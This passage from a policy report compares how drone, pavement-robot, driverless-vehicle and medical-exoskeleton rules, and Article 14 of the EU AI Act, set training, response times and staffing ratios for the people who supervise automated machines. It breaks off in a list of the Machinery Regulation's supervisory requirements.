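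The FAA's proposal would shift part of the duty to avoid collisions to the pilots of crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. These pilots would have to give way to delivery drones except in busy airspace, on the approaches to airports and in the most crowded areas. Pilots' associations object strongly. A drone is small and hard to see from a moving cockpit, so the pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter might not be able to comply. The FAA reopened comments on this point in January 2026. AVweb reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

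Operators would have to ensure adequate communications coverage and have a procedure for losing contact with the drone. The FAA's fact sheet doesn't give a maximum delay for commands. This omission is less serious than it would be for a remotely piloted aircraft because the drone would avoid traffic by itself, but a coordinator who decides to stop a delivery still needs the command to arrive in time.

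The records required by the rules could eventually show whether the ratios are safe. Operators would record the time and duration of each flight and the names of the staff assigned to it. They would also report to the FAA any unplanned landing or loss of control or communication. An investigator could use the flight records and incident reports to work out how many drones a coordinator had in the air when something went wrong, and compare that with the number on the coordinator's uneventful shifts.

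### How SORA sets crew requirements in Europe

Most drone deliveries in Europe fall into EU law's "specific" category, in which an operator normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency publishes SORA as an acceptable means of compliance, so an operator can use another method if the national authority agrees.

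SORA bases its crew requirements on the risk of the flight. The operator first scores the risk to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the population density beneath it. The operator then places the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft in one of four air risk classes, from ARC-a (lowest) to ARC-d. Together, the two results determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which ranges from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must supply stronger evidence for a list of safety objectives, several of which concern the crew.

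Under version 2.5 of SORA, a drone less than a metre across has an initial ground risk score of 5 if it flies at up to 25 metres per second over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. A well-tested parachute may reduce this to 4. If the operator can also show that few crewed aircraft use the airspace (ARC-b), the result is SAIL III. The crew objectives for training and fitness then apply at medium strength.

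| Strength | Training | Fitness for duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low (SAIL I and II) | The operator declares that the crew has had suitable training and keeps evidence of it | The operator has a policy under which crew members declare themselves fit |
| Medium (SAIL III and IV) | The operator has a syllabus and provides theoretical and practical training | The operator also sets suitable duty and rest times |
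| High (SAIL V and VI) | An independent body validates the syllabus and checks the crew's competence | Crew members are medically fit, and the operator has a system for managing fatigue |

Where the operator relies on a remote pilot to avoid other aircraft, SORA also requires the drone to respond to the pilot's commands within five seconds in ARC-b and three seconds in ARC-c. At 25 metres per second, the suburban drone travels 125 metres in five seconds and 75 metres in three. These delays are long by the standards of remote driving, but they can be adequate if the pilot detects the other aircraft early and the drone only has to descend.

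Part 108 would apply the same five hours and the same 14-hour day to nearly every commercial operator, while SORA's crew requirements start low and increase with the risk of the flight. The American approach is easier to inspect, but SORA's is easier to defend on safety grounds. However, SORA's crew criteria use words such as "adequate", so two national authorities could judge the same syllabus differently. SORA also sets light requirements for the interface, which matters a good deal to a person watching several drones. At SAIL III, the operator can evaluate the screens and controls by inspection or analysis, without testing them with pilots.

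EU law stays closer to the idea of a pilot: the operator must designate a remote pilot for each flight or, if the drone flies autonomously, assign the pilot's responsibilities to somebody. SORA sets no general limit on the number of drones per pilot, so the operator has to justify the number in its application. On both sides of the Atlantic, the company or the manufacturer proposes the ratio and an authority decides whether to accept it.

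### Pavement robots

In the United States, state legislatures have passed most of the laws on pavement robots, and cities may add their own restrictions. No federal agency regulates these robots as the FAA regulates aircraft. The state laws usually define a "personal delivery device" or something similar, give it roughly the rights and duties of a pedestrian, and require a company to be responsible for it.

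Washington State's 2019 law covers delivery devices that weigh less than 120 pounds (54 kg) unloaded and travel at no more than 6 mph. It defines them as machines that operate with the support and supervision of a remote operator, an employee or agent of the company who can control or monitor the device. Texas's law, passed the same year, allows speeds of up to 10 mph in pedestrian areas and 20 mph at the side of a road, and requires a human agent of the company to have "the capability to monitor or exercise physical control" over the device.

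Under the Texan wording, someone who could look at a robot's camera has the capability to monitor it, even while watching another robot or none at all. Neither state requires a training course or sets a response time, a maximum delay or a number of robots per operator. The lack of such rules may be reasonable for a light robot that can usually stop and wait, except where stopping creates a hazard, such as by blocking the only step-free route for someone in a wheelchair.

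The case for light regulation also weakens as the machines get bigger. Pennsylvania allows devices that weigh up to 550 pounds (249 kg) without their load to travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas and 25 mph on roads. A 550-pound device moving at 12 mph has about 18 times the kinetic energy of the heaviest device Washington allows, moving at that state's top permitted speed. A late or mistaken decision by a remote operator could therefore do much more harm.

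ISO 4448, a series on "public-area mobile robots", covers how robots share pavements and kerbs with people and with one another, including where they load, how they move among pedestrians and how they signal what they are about to do. State laws concentrate on the robot's weight and speed and on who is responsible for it. The series could fill a real gap, since a weight limit doesn't cover what a robot should do when it meets a blind pedestrian on a narrow pavement. But the first part, published in 2024, is a technical report that describes the subject and contains no requirements, so a company cannot comply with it and a legislature could not do much by citing it. It also doesn't cover how to train remote operators or how many robots to give them.

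UN vehicle rules do not yet have a clear category for delivery robots. Type-approval requirements depend on a vehicle's category, such as passenger cars or goods vehicles, and a small pavement robot fits none of the familiar ones. In June 2026, UN expert groups reported on their review of existing vehicle regulations, which had produced 92 proposed amendments to 88 regulations. They concluded that delivery robots and urban shuttles might need their own category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems*. Any new category would depend on what governments and industry ask for. It would let regulators write requirements to suit the machine, but pavement robots would still need rules for the people who supervise them.

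### Driverless vans, trucks and taxis

The EU has the clearest definition of a remote role for road vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the type approval of fully automated vehicles, including vans and shuttles within a defined area and trucks on a fixed route between two hubs. It has changed since 2022, most recently in March 2026. In its original form it allows the manufacturer's safety concept to include a "remote intervention operator", who may:

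- switch the automated driving system on or off, or restart it;
- ask the vehicle to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safe stop;
- confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed while standing still;
- ask a vehicle that has made such a stop to move to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h;
- change the route or the stopping points;
- help the passengers.

The operator provides remote assistance but "shall not drive" the vehicle, and the automated system performs the whole driving task throughout. The regulation allows someone to move the vehicle by remote control at up to 6 km/h, but only from within 10 metres and with the vehicle in direct sight, so a person in a distant control room cannot do it.

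The Commission also lists what the vehicle must provide for the operator. Its cameras must show the interior and surroundings clearly enough for the operator to assess the situation. Passengers must be able to call the operator by audio and video, and the operator must be able to open a powered door. When the vehicle reaches the edge of its operating conditions, it must stop safely and warn the operator, so it is already stationary if the operator responds slowly. It may set off again only after its own checks or the operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

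The regulation addresses training through the manufacturer's operating manual, which must contain instructions for the remote operator. It leaves the need for an operator to the safety concept, where a manufacturer that relies on one would have to explain how many vehicles that person can handle. The vehicle records each request it sends to the operator and each input it receives back, with times accurate to one second. An investigator could therefore distinguish a ten-second response from a one-minute response. The record is too coarse to measure a video delay of a few tenths of a second, although such a delay matters less for an operator who isn't steering.

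**Germany** regulates both kinds of remote work. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving created a "technical supervisor", who can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or switch it off, much like the EU's remote intervention operator. A 2022 ordinance sets unusually high qualifications, including an engineering degree or comparable technical qualification and training from the manufacturer. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

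The separate remote-driving regulation took effect on 1 December 2025 for a trial period of five years. It allows a person at a control station to drive a vehicle that has nobody at the wheel, within an area that the authorities have approved. Because this person is driving, they need a driving licence and special training, and can drive only one vehicle at a time. The authorities must consider the vehicle, the control station and the link between them. Germany therefore requires an engineer only when the vehicle drives itself. This distinction is sensible, although an engineering degree may not help somebody decide quickly whether a van can pass a parked lorry.

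Since its rules for driverless testing took effect in 2018, California has required manufacturers to maintain a training programme for remote operators and certify that each operator has completed it and holds a licence for the type of vehicle. Manufacturers must also continuously monitor the vehicle and the communication link. The rules do not limit delay or the number of vehicles per operator. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a revision that distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, since the 2018 definition of "remote operator" covers both.

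A California law that applies from July 2026 responds to robotaxis getting in the way of fire engines and police. Each vehicle must have a two-way voice link that lets emergency workers beside it reach a remote human operator, who must have the authority to immobilise the vehicle. When officials send an electronic notice to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This is one of the few limits on response time in any of these laws, but it applies to the company, which could meet it with software.

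Texas introduced regulations requiring licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The underlying statute, passed in 2025, requires companies that run driverless vehicles commercially to obtain state authorisation and tell emergency services how to reach a "fleet support specialist" who is available whenever the vehicles are operating. The statute does not define that person's training, location or workload, so a company could comply with a specialist who answers the telephone promptly but is responsible for forty vehicles.

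The United Kingdom defines more clearly than other countries when a remotely supervised vehicle is driving itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A van therefore isn't legally driving itself if a remote supervisor watches the video continuously, ready to brake, but it may be if it only requests advice when it meets a blocked road. A company can't rely on a person's quick reactions to make a weak system safe and still claim that the system drives itself.

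When a journey has no responsible user on board, the Act requires a licensed operator to detect problems and respond to them. The Act itself does not specify how much delay is acceptable or how many vehicles one person may supervise. It leaves the details to regulations, and the government plans to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in 2023 that people abroad should not be allowed to drive vehicles remotely on British roads, because British authorities would find it hard to enforce the law against them.

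### Remote assistance in the UN regulations

The two UN texts on automated driving that WP.29 adopted in June 2026 do not fill these gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group that drafted them sorted its future work into four lists in May. The first list covers matters that the original versions do not address, including remote assistance, connectivity and the signals that a vehicle gives to people outside it. Another list covers subjects that the texts already address but need to improve, including deactivation and the safety case.

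The omission does not prohibit remote assistance, and manufacturers will continue to use it. Draft guidance from the same spring allows them to rely on remote intervention when a vehicle has to follow instructions from police officers and other road safety agents, for example to pull over or to avoid a road. But the regulations set no requirements for the person who intervenes. A manufacturer could fill the gap with a voluntary best practice, such as the one the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium issued in August, and an authority could ask about remote staff when it examines the safety case. Two authorities might well ask for different things, however, even though each has to recognise the other's approvals under the 1958 agreement.

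In the table below, a dash means that the rule sets nothing specific on that point for remote staff.

| Rule | Training | Delay in the link | Location | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 (drones) | Knowledge test and refresher every two years | — | Normally within sight of the drone | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver |
| US Part 108 (drones, proposal) | Company training and five supervised hours on the model | Adequate coverage and a lost-link procedure, but no figure | Company base in the US | As many as the person can manage safely; ratio in the manufacturer's manual |
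| SORA (drones, Europe) | Stricter as risk rises | Five or three seconds where a pilot has to avoid aircraft | — | No fixed number; the operator justifies it |
| Washington State (pavement robots) | — | — | — | — |
| Texas (pavement robots) | — | — | — | — |
| ISO 4448, first part (pavement robots) | — | — | — | — |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (2022 text) | Instructions in the operating manual | Cameras good enough to assess the situation | Outside the vehicle | Depends on the manufacturer's safety concept |
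| German remote-driving regulation | Driving licence and special training | Authorities consider the link | At a control station | One at a time |
| California driverless-testing rules (2018) | Company programme and a licence for the vehicle type | Continuous monitoring of the link, but no figure | — | — |
| Texas driverless-vehicle statute (2025) | — | — | — | — |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | — (left to regulations) | — (left to regulations) | — (left to regulations) | — (left to regulations) |
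| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | — | — | — | — |

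## Rules for therapists, patients and rehabilitation robots

A patient wearing a walking exoskeleton cannot step back to see what it is doing. Its motors move the patient's legs, while the patient's weight, balance and remaining strength change what the motors have to do. A patient who has lost feeling below the waist after a spinal cord injury cannot feel a strap rubbing the skin there, and may notice that a knee has stopped only when the upper body starts to tip.

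Patients relearn to walk by trying, so they must do part of the work themselves. A robot that made every step for them would give them little practice, but one that helped too little could let them fall. A therapist sets the amount of help between these extremes and changes it as the patient recovers.

Therapists usually have training on the device, but few are engineers. Patients may have no technical training, and may be tired or in pain. The rules therefore have to account for users with widely different abilities, and for changes in the patient's abilities from month to month.

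### Shared control and situation awareness

The main standard for rehabilitation robots is IEC 80601-2-78, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published with ISO in 2019. IEC sells the full text, but the preview of the European edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), gives the scope, definitions and table of contents. The standard covers medical robots that physically interact with a patient to treat, assess, compensate for or ease a movement impairment. Artificial limbs and electric wheelchairs have their own standards.

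The table of contents lists diagrams of control shared between the patient and the robot, and between the patient, the robot and an operator. In another arrangement, the patient and the robot control the movement while the operator adjusts that control, as a therapist does by turning the assistance up or down. IEC's medical standards define the operator as whoever handles the equipment, so a patient at home can also be the operator.

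The standard defines situation awareness as the operator's "perception, comprehension and projection" of the robot's behaviour in its environment. A therapist might have to notice a temperature warning, understand that the knee motor is about to shut down, and foresee that the patient will lose support mid-step. This idea of attention is more demanding than the one in UN Regulation 171, which largely tests where a driver is looking.

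IEC also distinguishes emergency stops from protective stops. A person triggers an emergency stop as a last resort, and the robot must not restart automatically afterwards. The robot itself triggers a protective stop when it detects a potentially hazardous situation, and its software may help it restart. An emergency stop doesn't necessarily cut all the power, and during a protective stop the motors of a robot such as an exoskeleton may hold the patient's limbs in a stable position.

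How safely an exoskeleton can stop depends on what else is supporting the patient. *Safety Testing in Healthcare Robotics* (2019), by the product-testing company UL Solutions, lists four situations that the standard covers: walking with only the exoskeleton's support, with crutches or a frame, with another person's support, and in a suspension system. A sudden stop could throw a patient on crutches to the floor, but would only be a nuisance to one held up by a harness.

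The standard is being revised. The scope statement of the draft, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), limits it to devices with a "level of autonomy" above zero, meaning that at least one function has some autonomy. The revised standard would not cover a machine that moves a patient's joint with no autonomy.

### Giving a person a task in the risk analysis

ISO 14971, the general standard on risk management for medical devices, requires a manufacturer to identify hazardous situations, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and reduce any risk that is too high. The manufacturer must consider a safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer must set and defend its own.

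IEC 62366-1, on usability engineering, deals with the errors people make when using a device. The manufacturer identifies the interface features that affect safety, describes the situations in which a use error could cause harm, and then tests them. A formative evaluation during design looks for weaknesses. A summative evaluation at the end is meant to provide evidence that people can use the finished interface safely.

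IEC's *Amendment 1* (2024), which updates the rehabilitation robot standard, connects the two processes and revises four worked examples. For an exoskeleton whose wearer walks with crutches, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An overheated motor may stop abruptly, so that the patient loses balance and falls.
2. The manufacturer decides that this risk needs reducing.
3. It gives each person a task. The patient presses any key to stop the exoskeleton, keeps balance with the crutches and calls for help. The therapist brings a chair and steadies the patient.
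4. It asks whether both people will be aware enough of the situation to do this.
5. It designs a warning of the imminent shutdown that the operator can perceive and tell apart from other signals, and explains in the documents what makes the motor shut down.

The fourth step is the most valuable because whenever a safeguard depends on somebody's awareness, the manufacturer has to return to usability engineering and make sure the person will have that awareness. The example also shows that much can depend on the warning, since pressing a key does little for a patient whose motor has already stopped, and the chair helps only if a therapist is close by.

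In another example, one therapist supervises several robots, any of which may bend a patient's joint too far or too fast. The therapist has to stop the right one, so the signals must be easy to tell apart. Like the FAA's proposal for drones, the amendment sets no maximum number of machines per person, but it shows manufacturers how to find out whether their number is too high.

These examples are guidance, but the standard's main text requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable loss of situation awareness as a source of use error. The amendment also says that IEC 62366-1 requires a summative evaluation of the scenarios that could lead to harm, including the operator's awareness. However, in one example, where the danger is that the therapist fails to notice that a patient is no longer fit to continue, IEC considers a formative evaluation sufficient because judging awareness is subjective.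 This is a weakness, since spotting a patient in trouble is one of the therapist's most important tasks.

### Machines that adjust themselves

IEC 60601-1-10 applies to devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust their own output to control it. A training robot, for example, might make an exercise easier to keep the patient's heart rate within a range. The published abstract of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007) lists adaptive, fuzzy and neural-network controllers among those covered, so the committee was considering learning methods by then.

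Cyberdyne's HAL exoskeleton uses electrical signals from the wearer's muscles to trigger and control its movement, according to Innolitics (2017), which publishes summaries of US device clearances. A signal like this can be a command without being a body variable that the machine regulates. A manufacturer has to work out whether its machine regulates a body variable before it can tell whether this standard applies.

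The table of contents in IEC (2007) lists clauses on instructions for use, usability, alarms and logging of the controller's variables. A log could help an investigator determine whether a patient stumbled before or after the controller changed its output. The standard also defines a "fallback mode", and IEC 80601-2-78 relates its own protective stop to this mode.

The technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1 offers guidance on devices with a "degree of autonomy". Its preview, *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC, 2017), defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from the current state and sensing, without human intervention. *Industrial and Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Haidegger, Virk and colleagues, 2020) summarises the report's method as dividing a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. A person, a computer or sometimes both may perform each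 function.

In a simple exoskeleton, sensors might monitor the wearer's posture and software might work out which movements are possible. The wearer could then choose one with a button, and the motors would carry it out. Listing these steps describes the division of work in more detail than a single SAE level does, but it doesn't by itself establish who must act when the machine fails.

The IEC report has headings on the operator's awareness, reaction time and ability to detect errors in a more autonomous device, but it contains no requirements. IEC acknowledges in the report that existing medical standards did not fully address higher degrees of autonomy, and that the subject was changing too fast for general standardisation.

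### Personal care robots

An exoskeleton that helps a healthy person climb stairs comes under ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, though it may look much like one that treats a patient after a stroke. According to Haidegger and colleagues, the standard covers mobile servants, machines that carry people, and physical assistants such as wearable robots, but excludes medical applications. They describe its instructions on incorrect autonomous decisions and actions as unique in machinery safety.

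The manufacturer's stated purpose largely determines which standard applies, but the manufacturer also has to consider foreseeable misuse. If buyers are likely to use a leisure exoskeleton for rehabilitation, the company may have to do both a medical and a non-medical risk assessment. Haidegger and colleagues worry that requiring both could make these products unaffordable. But a patient who buys the leisure version may have no therapist to set its limits, so a single assessment could miss the main danger.

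*Laying down the rules for safer wearable robots*, a CORDIS article on EU-funded research into ISO 13482, describes the rules for personal care robots as full of gaps and inconsistencies. ISO has been revising the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, and its draft broadens the scope to service robots in general. The 2026 draft of IEC 80601-2-78 still refers to the 2014 edition.

### The American rule for powered exoskeletons

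The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a rule specifically for powered leg exoskeletons. It began with a June 2014 order that placed one product, ReWalk, in class II, for moderate risk. FDA (2015) then wrote that classification into the regulations, with "special controls" that later manufacturers must also meet. These manufacturers can use the 510(k) route by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Powered Exoskeletons Regulatory Background*, a set of slides by FDA reviewer Saha, lists the Indego and Ekso exoskeletons among the first to use this route.

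The text of the rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Powered lower extremity exoskeleton*. Some of its eight controls concern only the machine, including its materials, batteries and software. Others concern people:

- **Clinical testing** must cover the proposed conditions of use, including the level of supervision and the kind of terrain and obstacles that wearers will meet.
- **Training** must enable the clinician, the user and the companion to recognise safe places to use the device, use all its safety features, and operate it in realistic conditions.
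- **Labelling** must explain how to fit and program the device and describe its controls, modes and safety features. It must also summarise the clinical testing, including adverse events and how much supervision or assistance the participants had.

The training requirement specifies what people must be able to do afterwards, whereas the FAA's proposal for drones sets a number of hours. Specifying abilities is better suited to a safety argument, because the same number of hours may be plenty for one companion and too few for another. However, the rule doesn't specify how reliably people must perform these tasks or when they need refresher training.

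The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors describes how to test whether people can use a device. It concentrates on "critical tasks", which could cause serious harm if users perform them wrongly or not at all. The manufacturer should watch representative users attempt these tasks in realistic conditions, after training similar to what real users will get. The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. For an exoskeleton, this could mean 15 clinicians, 15 wearers and 15 companions.

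A test with 15 companions is likely to find common problems but miss rare ones. If one companion in ten would press the wrong button, the group has a 79 per cent chance of including at least one who does. If the figure is one in a hundred, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Even if all 15 succeed, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18 per cent, so the test cannot establish the 99 per cent success rate that defines "simply controllable" in the car industry's ISO 26262 standard.

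### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) has applied since May 2021. It sets general requirements for all medical devices and has no counterpart to the American rule for exoskeletons. A powered exoskeleton usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices.

The regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error, taking into account users' knowledge, training, and medical and physical condition. For devices that lay people use, manufacturers must also allow for variation in these users' technique and surroundings. A patient's spouse acting as a companion would normally count as a lay person. The instructions must state any special training that users or other people need, but the manufacturer decides whether a companion is necessary, and the notified body can question that decision.

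European manufacturers can use standards to show that they meet the law. If the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European edition of IEC 80601-2-78 supports the directive that preceded the current regulation, and the page for the 2026 draft lists no directive or regulation. A manufacturer can still use the standard as evidence, but following it may not be enough to show that a product meets the law.

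### One exoskeleton from clinic to home

The Indego, a walking exoskeleton that Parker Hannifin developed, shows how the human roles change along the way. According to Innolitics, an early clearance allowed people with spinal cord injuries from T7 to L5, roughly the middle of the back to its base, to use it while a specially trained companion supervised. People with injuries from T4 to T6, who tend to have less control of their trunk, could use it only in rehabilitation institutions. The table follows a patient in the first group.

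| Stage | Who can start it | Who can limit it | Who can stop it | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription and fitting | Nobody, until a clinician prescribes it | The clinician, by assessing the patient and fitting and programming the device | The clinician, by ending the trial | FDA special controls on prescription and labelling |
| Training in the clinic | The patient, with the therapist supervising | The therapist, through the settings and the choice of exercise | The patient or therapist; the robot, by a protective stop | FDA clearance; IEC 80601-2-78 on stopping and awareness |
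| Preparing for home | The patient, with the companion practising supervision | The trainer, who can withhold certification | The patient, companion or trainer; the robot | FDA control on training; the certification programme in the clearance |
| Use at home | The patient, with the companion supervising | The clinic's settings and the labelled restrictions; the companion, by refusing to go ahead | The patient or companion; the robot | FDA clearance and training control; IEC 80601-2-78 with its home-use requirements |

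The American rule requires all three people to be able to use the device's safety features, the clearance specifies who must supervise, and the IEC standard defines the kinds of stop. None of them explicitly sets out the assignments in the table, so the manufacturer has to combine them into a working procedure.

Without a therapist in the home, much of the ability to foresee trouble is lost. In IEC's crutch example, the companion would have to bring the chair. The clearance uses the word "supervision" without specifying whether the companion should hold the patient, walk alongside or merely be in the room. The difference matters because a companion on the other side of a kitchen is unlikely to catch somebody who has started to fall. A good training programme would specify how close the companion should stay and have them practise a sudden stop.

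Another IEC example involves a slower hazard, in which a patient's robot runs out of power outdoors and leaves them stranded. The operator is responsible for planning each outing so that it ends before the battery runs out. The operator may well be the patient, who needs to know whether the remaining charge will get them home, and a battery percentage may not be enough to tell them.

A later clearance, which Innolitics also summarises, expanded the Indego's permitted uses. It allows rehabilitation centres to use the device with people whose spinal injuries are as high as C7, at the base of the neck. It also covers people paralysed on one side by a stroke, provided that at least one arm scores four out of five for motor function. Innolitics gives no reason for this condition, but the patient probably needs a strong arm to hold a cane or crutch. The arm score is one of the few numerical requirements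 for physical ability in any of the three industries.

HAL's 2017 clearance restricts it to medical facilities, where patients must use it under trained medical supervision and with a body-weight support system.

These conditions mainly bind the manufacturer. The FDA controls what a company may sell and promote, but it doesn't police how patients use devices at home, and a patient who walks alone while the companion is out is unlikely to be breaking any law. Manufacturers therefore have to treat unaccompanied use as foreseeable misuse.

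### A mature practice and a changing machine

Medical usability engineering is arguably the most mature human-factors practice in the three industries. Manufacturers must identify the errors that could cause harm and, in most cases, watch representative users attempt the relevant tasks before the device goes on sale. By contrast, under Regulation 171, inspectors judge driver engagement from a car's design, and SORA allows some drone operators to assess an interface without testing it with pilots. IEC justifies its requirements on situation awareness by saying that many other industries have dealt with the subject poorly, "often with catastrophic results".

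There is less evidence that the practice prevents injuries. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) reports that developers commonly assess safety by counting adverse events, and that there are gaps in knowledge and best practice. A trial with a few dozen patients can easily miss a kind of fall that affects one wearer in a hundred. The medical industry may therefore have the best procedures without being able to show that its users are safer.

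Another criticism is that these procedures rely on the device's behaviour staying fixed. A summative evaluation tests a finished interface, and a companion learns how the machine behaves at the time of training. An exoskeleton that adapts to its wearer might, after three months, begin each step slightly earlier than it used to. The controls and the manual would be the same, but the wearer and the companion might no longer anticipate its movements correctly, which is the "projection" part of situation awareness, and no alarm would alert them.

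IEC 60601-1-10 has covered adaptive controllers since 2007, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to keep collecting and reviewing information after a sale, and the FDA can approve some planned software changes in advance. These are substantial safeguards for medical devices, but none of them clearly requires anyone to recheck whether a particular wearer and companion can still predict and stop a machine that has adapted.

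Therapists already reassess patients as they recover, and the IEC's report on autonomy includes guidance on patients' changing needs and abilities. A therapist could use the same appointment to have the wearer and companion practise stopping the exoskeleton given how it now behaves.

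## General AI standards on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI in any industry, whereas the rules for cars, drones and medical robots each cover one kind of machine. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific requirements, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

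The Act divides duties between a provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it professionally. Article 14 mainly binds the provider.

### Article 14 clause by clause

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

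The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do. In the hypothetical examples below, a therapist supervises an exoskeleton that adjusts its own assistance.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies | Know which kinds of patient the training data covered, and notice when the device responds oddly to this one |
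| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output ("automation bias") | Keep checking the patient after fifty sessions in which the device chose well |
| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Tell whether a drop in assistance means a stronger patient or a slipped sensor |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Set the assistance by hand |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the motors without dropping the patient |

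The fifth paragraph requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on remote biometric identification, with exceptions for police and border work. This is the only numerical requirement in Article 14, which does not specify how quickly an overseer must notice a fault or how often they must succeed. The five abilities also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that some overseers need less.

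Clause 4(b) is the weakest of the five for machines that move. It requires the provider to enable people to be aware of over-reliance, but a driver can know about automation bias and still stop watching the road. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how the system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. It also describes the awareness requirement as hard to enforce.

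Clause 4(d), on reversing a system's output, suits administrative decisions such as loan refusals better than physical movement, because nobody can reverse a step that ended in a fall. Clause 4(e) suits machines well because it requires a safe state as well as a stop. The IEC's rehabilitation standard similarly lets motors hold a patient's limbs in position.

The German technology association VDE explains in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend use if a risk arises. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. When a patient takes an exoskeleton home, there may be no deployer unless the clinic keeps authority over its use. The duty to provide a trained overseer could therefore lapse when the therapist is no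 longer present.

### How far the article reaches

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Products covered by the laws in Section A of the annex must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Most of the Act does not apply to products covered by the laws in Section B, but those laws are meant to include corresponding requirements eventually.

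Machinery was in Section A until July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to Section B to avoid overlap between the two sets of rules. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Machine | Main EU law | Effect of Article 14 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
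| Most cars, vans and trucks | Vehicle type approval (Section B) | Indirect, through future vehicle rules | None fixed |
| Delivery drone | Civil aviation regulation (Section B) | Indirect, through future aviation rules | None fixed |
| Pavement robot or leisure exoskeleton | Machinery Regulation (Section B) | Indirect, through requirements that the Commission must add | By 2 August 2028 |
| Rehabilitation exoskeleton | Medical Device Regulation (Section A) | Direct, if the AI is high-risk | 2 August 2028 |

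The date for medical devices is a year later than originally set. The uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, have an earlier date of 2 December 2027.

The Act's indirect effect is stronger for machinery than for aviation. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements "into account", but it could still depart from Article 14. The Omnibus extended this duty to seven articles of the aviation regulation, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. For machinery, the Commission must ensure that the new requirements reflect the relevant parts of the Act and give a consistent level of protection, which leaves it much less room to depart from the Act.

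Even the direct route has exceptions, because under the amended definition a component is a safety component only if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to the recitals, software meant solely for user assistance or convenience does not fulfil a safety function. A manufacturer might claim that an exoskeleton's step-timing software falls into this group, but the software would still qualify as a safety component if its failure could make the wearer fall.

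Products already on sale are exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. For example, a manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of an exoskeleton model in July 2028 can keep selling that model under this exemption. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where Section A laws already protect people well enough to limit duties under the AI Act. It could limit Article 14 for medical devices on this ground. Medical usability engineering is stricter than Article 14 in some ways, since it involves watching users attempt critical tasks. However, the detailed testing comes from a voluntary standard, and the Commission is supposed to compare laws.

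The Omnibus also softened the Act's general duty on staff "AI literacy". Providers and deployers must take measures to support it, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level, and the new text states that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

### Supervisors of autonomous mobile machinery

Supervisors of delivery robots will get specific rules before then, when the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), starts to apply on 20 January 2027. Annex III contains requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, which carries out its essential safety functions without permanent interaction with an operator. Farm and warehouse machines are typical examples, but a pavement robot outside vehicle type approval would probably qualify too.

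Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that works as follows:

- The supervisor receives information remotely and does not have to watch continuously.
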